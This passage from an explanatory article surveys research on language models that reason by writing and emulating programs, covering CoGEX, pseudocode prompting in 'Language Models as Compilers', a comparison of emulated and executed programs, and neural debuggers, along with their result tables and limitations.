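    return {"ending": ending, "rule": rule, "answer": plural}
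```

It then writes the call `pluralize_word("corpus")` and, after that, a dictionary, Python's structure for storing values under names:

```
{"ending": "us", "rule": "replace -us with -ora", "answer": "corpora"}
```

The dictionary holds the intermediate variables as well as the answer, so it works as a short scratchpad. A programmer writing `find_pluralization_rule` would need a long list of exceptions, since the rule that turns "cactus" into "cacti" would turn "corpus" into "corpi". A language model has seen the word in its training text and can supply the right rule.

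Let I be the instruction, A the input, P the program, C the call and O the output dictionary. A CoGEX model can work in two ways:

Write a program and emulate it: (I, A) → (P, C) → O

Emulate a program it receives: (I, A, P) → C → O

The second way lets a user keep one program and apply it to any number of inputs.

Weir and colleagues built the training data from Alpaca, a collection of about 52,000 instructions with answers. GPT-4 converted each example in three steps:

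1. It turned the input and the answer into Python data. The text "Ribbon, Tie, Pen", for instance, became a list of three strings.
2. It wrote a plan of at most three steps, general enough to work for other inputs.
3. It turned the plan into a program with the steps as comments, called the program on the example's input, and wrote the output dictionary.

The prompt for the last step allowed calls to undefined functions, as long as their names made their purpose clear. It also discouraged programs that fit only one input, so `pluralize_word(word)` was preferable to `pluralize_corpus()`.

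GPT-4 wrote the intermediate values in this data with the final answer already in its prompt, whereas an execution trace records values from a real run. Nothing checks whether GPT-4's values follow from the code, so they may just be a plausible account of how a program could reach that answer.

The researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion parameters on the result. On two GPUs, this took about 12 hours for the smaller model and about 20 hours for the larger one.

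### Searching for one program per task

A CoGEX model can write a new program for every question, but some programs work better than others. Weir and colleagues therefore search for a single program that suits a whole task. The search needs up to 1,000 questions with known answers:

1. The model writes one candidate program for each of 300 questions.
2. It emulates each candidate on all 300. If a candidate scores below a set threshold, the model writes another.
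3. It emulates the surviving candidates on the other 700 questions, which gives a ranking.
4. The user keeps the best program, or the best three with a majority vote on each answer.

The search leaves the model's parameters unchanged, and the user has to store only a short piece of text.

An example from Social IQa, a test of reasoning about people's behavior, shows why the choice of program matters. One candidate program, written for a question about Sasha, includes a step to work out what action Sasha needs to take. That step is useless for a question about how to describe Casey, who gave a friend money for the cinema. A more general candidate analyzes the context and then picks the most likely answer, so it works for both questions.

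The researchers compared CoGEX with two baselines that start from the same Llama 2 models. One is fine-tuned on the original Alpaca data and prompted without examples. The other is not fine-tuned but is prompted with two similar solved examples, retrieved from the same 1,000. The table shows the average over nine tasks.

| Method | 7 billion parameters | 13 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, no examples | 49.9% | 59.5% |
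| Llama 2, two examples | 48.3% | 59.4% |
| CoGEX, search with 10 examples | 56.7% | 61.7% |
| CoGEX, search with 1,000, best program | 60.0% | 65.1% |
| CoGEX, search with 1,000, best three | 60.8% | 66.1% |

The gains vary a lot between tasks. For the smaller model, this table compares the best three programs with whichever baseline did better on each task:

| Task | Better baseline | CoGEX |
|---|---|---|
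| Adding large numbers | 35.2% | 63.6% |
| Tracking coin flips | 49.5% | 61.9% |
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 70.6% | 79.2% |
| Math word problems (SVAMP) | 34.7% | 42.7% |
| Common-sense questions | 46.8% | 52.4% |
| Social IQa | 54.1% | 59.3% |
| Positive or negative film reviews | 87.3% | 90.9% |
| Naming the emotion in a sentence | 55.2% | 56.0% |
| Sorting words | 45.5% | 40.8% |

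The largest gain is in adding large numbers, which an interpreter does perfectly. Weir and colleagues acknowledge that calling an interpreter may be better for such tasks. On the less formal tasks that motivated the method, the gains range from about one to nine points. The larger model gains less, with 0.6 points on common-sense questions and 2.1 on Social IQa. Each score comes from a single training run.

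### What the structure contributes

CoGEX combines a search over programs, reasoning written as code, and emulation of that code. The paper's comparisons only partly separate the effects of these three components.

Without the search, when the same model wrote a new program for each question, it did substantially worse on seven of the nine tasks and about as well on the other two, adding numbers and sorting words. The search uses up to 1,000 labelled examples to choose a program, while the Alpaca model gets none and the other baseline gets two at a time. The Alpaca model also had no similar search for the best wording of its instructions, so part of CoGEX's lead may come from having labelled examples to choose with. Fine-tuning on those examples did better than the search when there were many of them, though with 500 the search still did better on four of the nine tasks.

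To test whether the code itself helped, the researchers trained a version that writes only the plan in ordinary language, with the same output dictionary, and then searched for the best plan. This version matched the programs on grammar, film reviews, emotions and word sorting, but did much worse on coin flips, word problems and adding numbers. Code therefore helped most on tasks that resemble ordinary programming, where an interpreter is often the better choice.

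The programs suggest why code makes little difference elsewhere. One program in the paper, for math word problems, calls three functions, `identify_key_numbers`, `understand_problem_context` and `perform_math_operations`. It defines none of them, so it is a three-step plan in code notation. For a boy with 36 cookies who gives away 14 and eats 10, the model correctly returns 12, but the subtraction happens inside an undefined function.

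No experiment isolates the effect of the emulation. That would require training a model to write the same program and then give only the answer, without the intermediate values. The published cases show that a correct answer can follow a faulty emulation. In one, a coin starts heads up, and two of four people flip it. The program lists the flips, finds the outcome of each, and tracks the coin. The model should have recorded tails after the first flip and heads after the second, but it recorded heads both times and correctly answered "heads". Weir and colleagues present this as a sound program that the model simulated wrongly. With an odd number of flips, the same mistake would have produced a wrong answer.

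Such errors are harder to catch than errors in an ordinary trace because there is no real run to check them against. Chain of Code avoids part of the problem because Python runs the lines it can, so only the simulated results of the undefined functions are in doubt.

### Pseudocode as instructions

*Language Models as Compilers* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2024) also uses one program per task, but without the training and the search. In the first stage, called Think, a language model works out the logic that all examples of a task share and writes it as pseudocode, an informal program meant for a reader rather than a computer. In the second, called Execute, a model simulates the pseudocode for each question. The two stages can use different models, and pseudocode written by GPT-3.5 Turbo also helped the smaller CodeLlama models.

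With GPT-3.5 Turbo, this method did better on every task tested than either answering immediately or writing a new Python program for each question. The Python programs got only 0.4% right on two tasks, Dyck Language (completing a sequence of brackets) and Temporal Sequences (working out when someone was free). Chae and colleagues also report that the method scored 32.3 points higher than Chain of Code.

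These comparisons reflect prompting more than the limits of Python. The Python-only version in *Chain of Code* scored 99% and 93% on tasks with the same names, using text-davinci-003 and three solved examples of each, so a suitable program clearly exists for both. GPT-3.5 Turbo probably failed to write one without such examples, and shared pseudocode meant it didn't have to devise a new program each time.

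In an ablation, Chae and colleagues removed the comments from the pseudocode and replaced the variable names with letters such as X and Y. Accuracy fell significantly, most of all on Temporal Sequences. These changes would make no difference to an interpreter, so the model evidently relied on the names and comments as instructions in ordinary language. Statements that print intermediate values were also crucial, which agrees with the evidence for scratchpads. Pseudocode still worked better than a plan with similar content written in ordinary language.

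In the closest test on recent models, Tong and colleagues used complete programs. They had models emulate each program, ran the program itself, and also had models solve the same problems in ordinary language, with code forbidden. If the form of a program helped a model reason, emulation should have produced better results than ordinary language.

| Model | Ordinary language | Program emulated | Program run in Python |
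|---|---|---|---|
| Six main models | 17.2% | 17.4% | 48.8% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 47.7% | 47.7% | 56.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 42.6% | 41.4% | 54.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 52.7% | 73.4% | 77.5% |

In the first three rows, emulating a program was no better than reasoning in words. Emulation scored higher than ordinary language for Claude Opus 4.6, but that row doesn't settle the question. Its scores cover 330 problems in ordinary language, 158 with emulation and 138 with Python, and the 158 may have been easier. If every unscored problem out of 350 counted as wrong, the order would reverse, with about 50% for ordinary language, 33% for emulation and 31% for Python. On the same count, GPT-5.4 would still score about nine points higher with Python than with emulation.

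### Neural debuggers

A pseudo-program leaves gaps for the model to fill, but the neural debugger of Beck and colleagues works with ordinary Python code. It responds to breakpoints and commands such as "step over". A user can start from any program state by writing it into the prompt, whereas a conventional debugger has to run the program again after a change.

The model learns to predict in both directions:

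Forwards: p(later state | earlier state, command)

Backwards: p(earlier state | later state, command)

Beck and colleagues reversed the order of the states in their recorded runs so that the model could also move backward through a program. The model can step back one line, step back over a whole function call, or jump to the start of a function and predict its inputs, but it can't use breakpoints when moving backward.

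Running a program backwards is ambiguous because many inputs can lead to the same output. If a function sorts a list and returns [1, 2, 3], the original list could have been in any of six orders. The model assigns probabilities to the possible earlier states and can produce several by sampling. This could be useful for fuzzing, where a tester needs varied inputs.

On CRUXEval, which accepts any input that works, the models had to jump straight to the answer without writing the states in between.

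| Model | Finding an input | Output, jump to the return | Output, breakpoint at the return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 billion parameters, 50 billion tokens | 40.7% | 34.4% | 44.9% |
| 1.8 billion parameters, 150 billion tokens | 53.6% | 48.0% | 57.7% |
| Fine-tuned CWM, 50 billion tokens | 66.5% | 77.9% | 83.2% |

The breakpoint works better than the plain jump, probably because it specifies which line will return the value. The fine-tuned CWM comes within five points of the 87.7% that the original CWM reached with a full trace, while generating far less text.

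Backward prediction looks worse in the tests of single states partly because those tests count only the state from the recorded run as correct. Other states could equally well have come before, so even a perfect model would score below 100%.

Most forward errors are in variable values and return values. The models predict the next line and the type of event, such as a call or a return, much more reliably. Single steps are easier to predict than jumps, and accuracy falls as a jump skips a larger share of the run. The fall is steeper for the small models, though sampling several answers makes it more likely that one is right.

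Beck and colleagues name emulating code that cannot run as one of the main uses for a neural debugger, but they did not test this use. All their reference answers come from programs that ran. They also have not yet tried using the models to repair programs, and McMilin lists neural debugging in a talk as one of many unexplored uses of code world models.

Researchers could test the missing-code case by recording a program's run, then hiding one of its packages or the body of one of its functions before showing the program to the model. The recorded states would be the correct answers. For a function like `is_sarcastic`, which nobody can write, researchers would need to use people's judgments instead.
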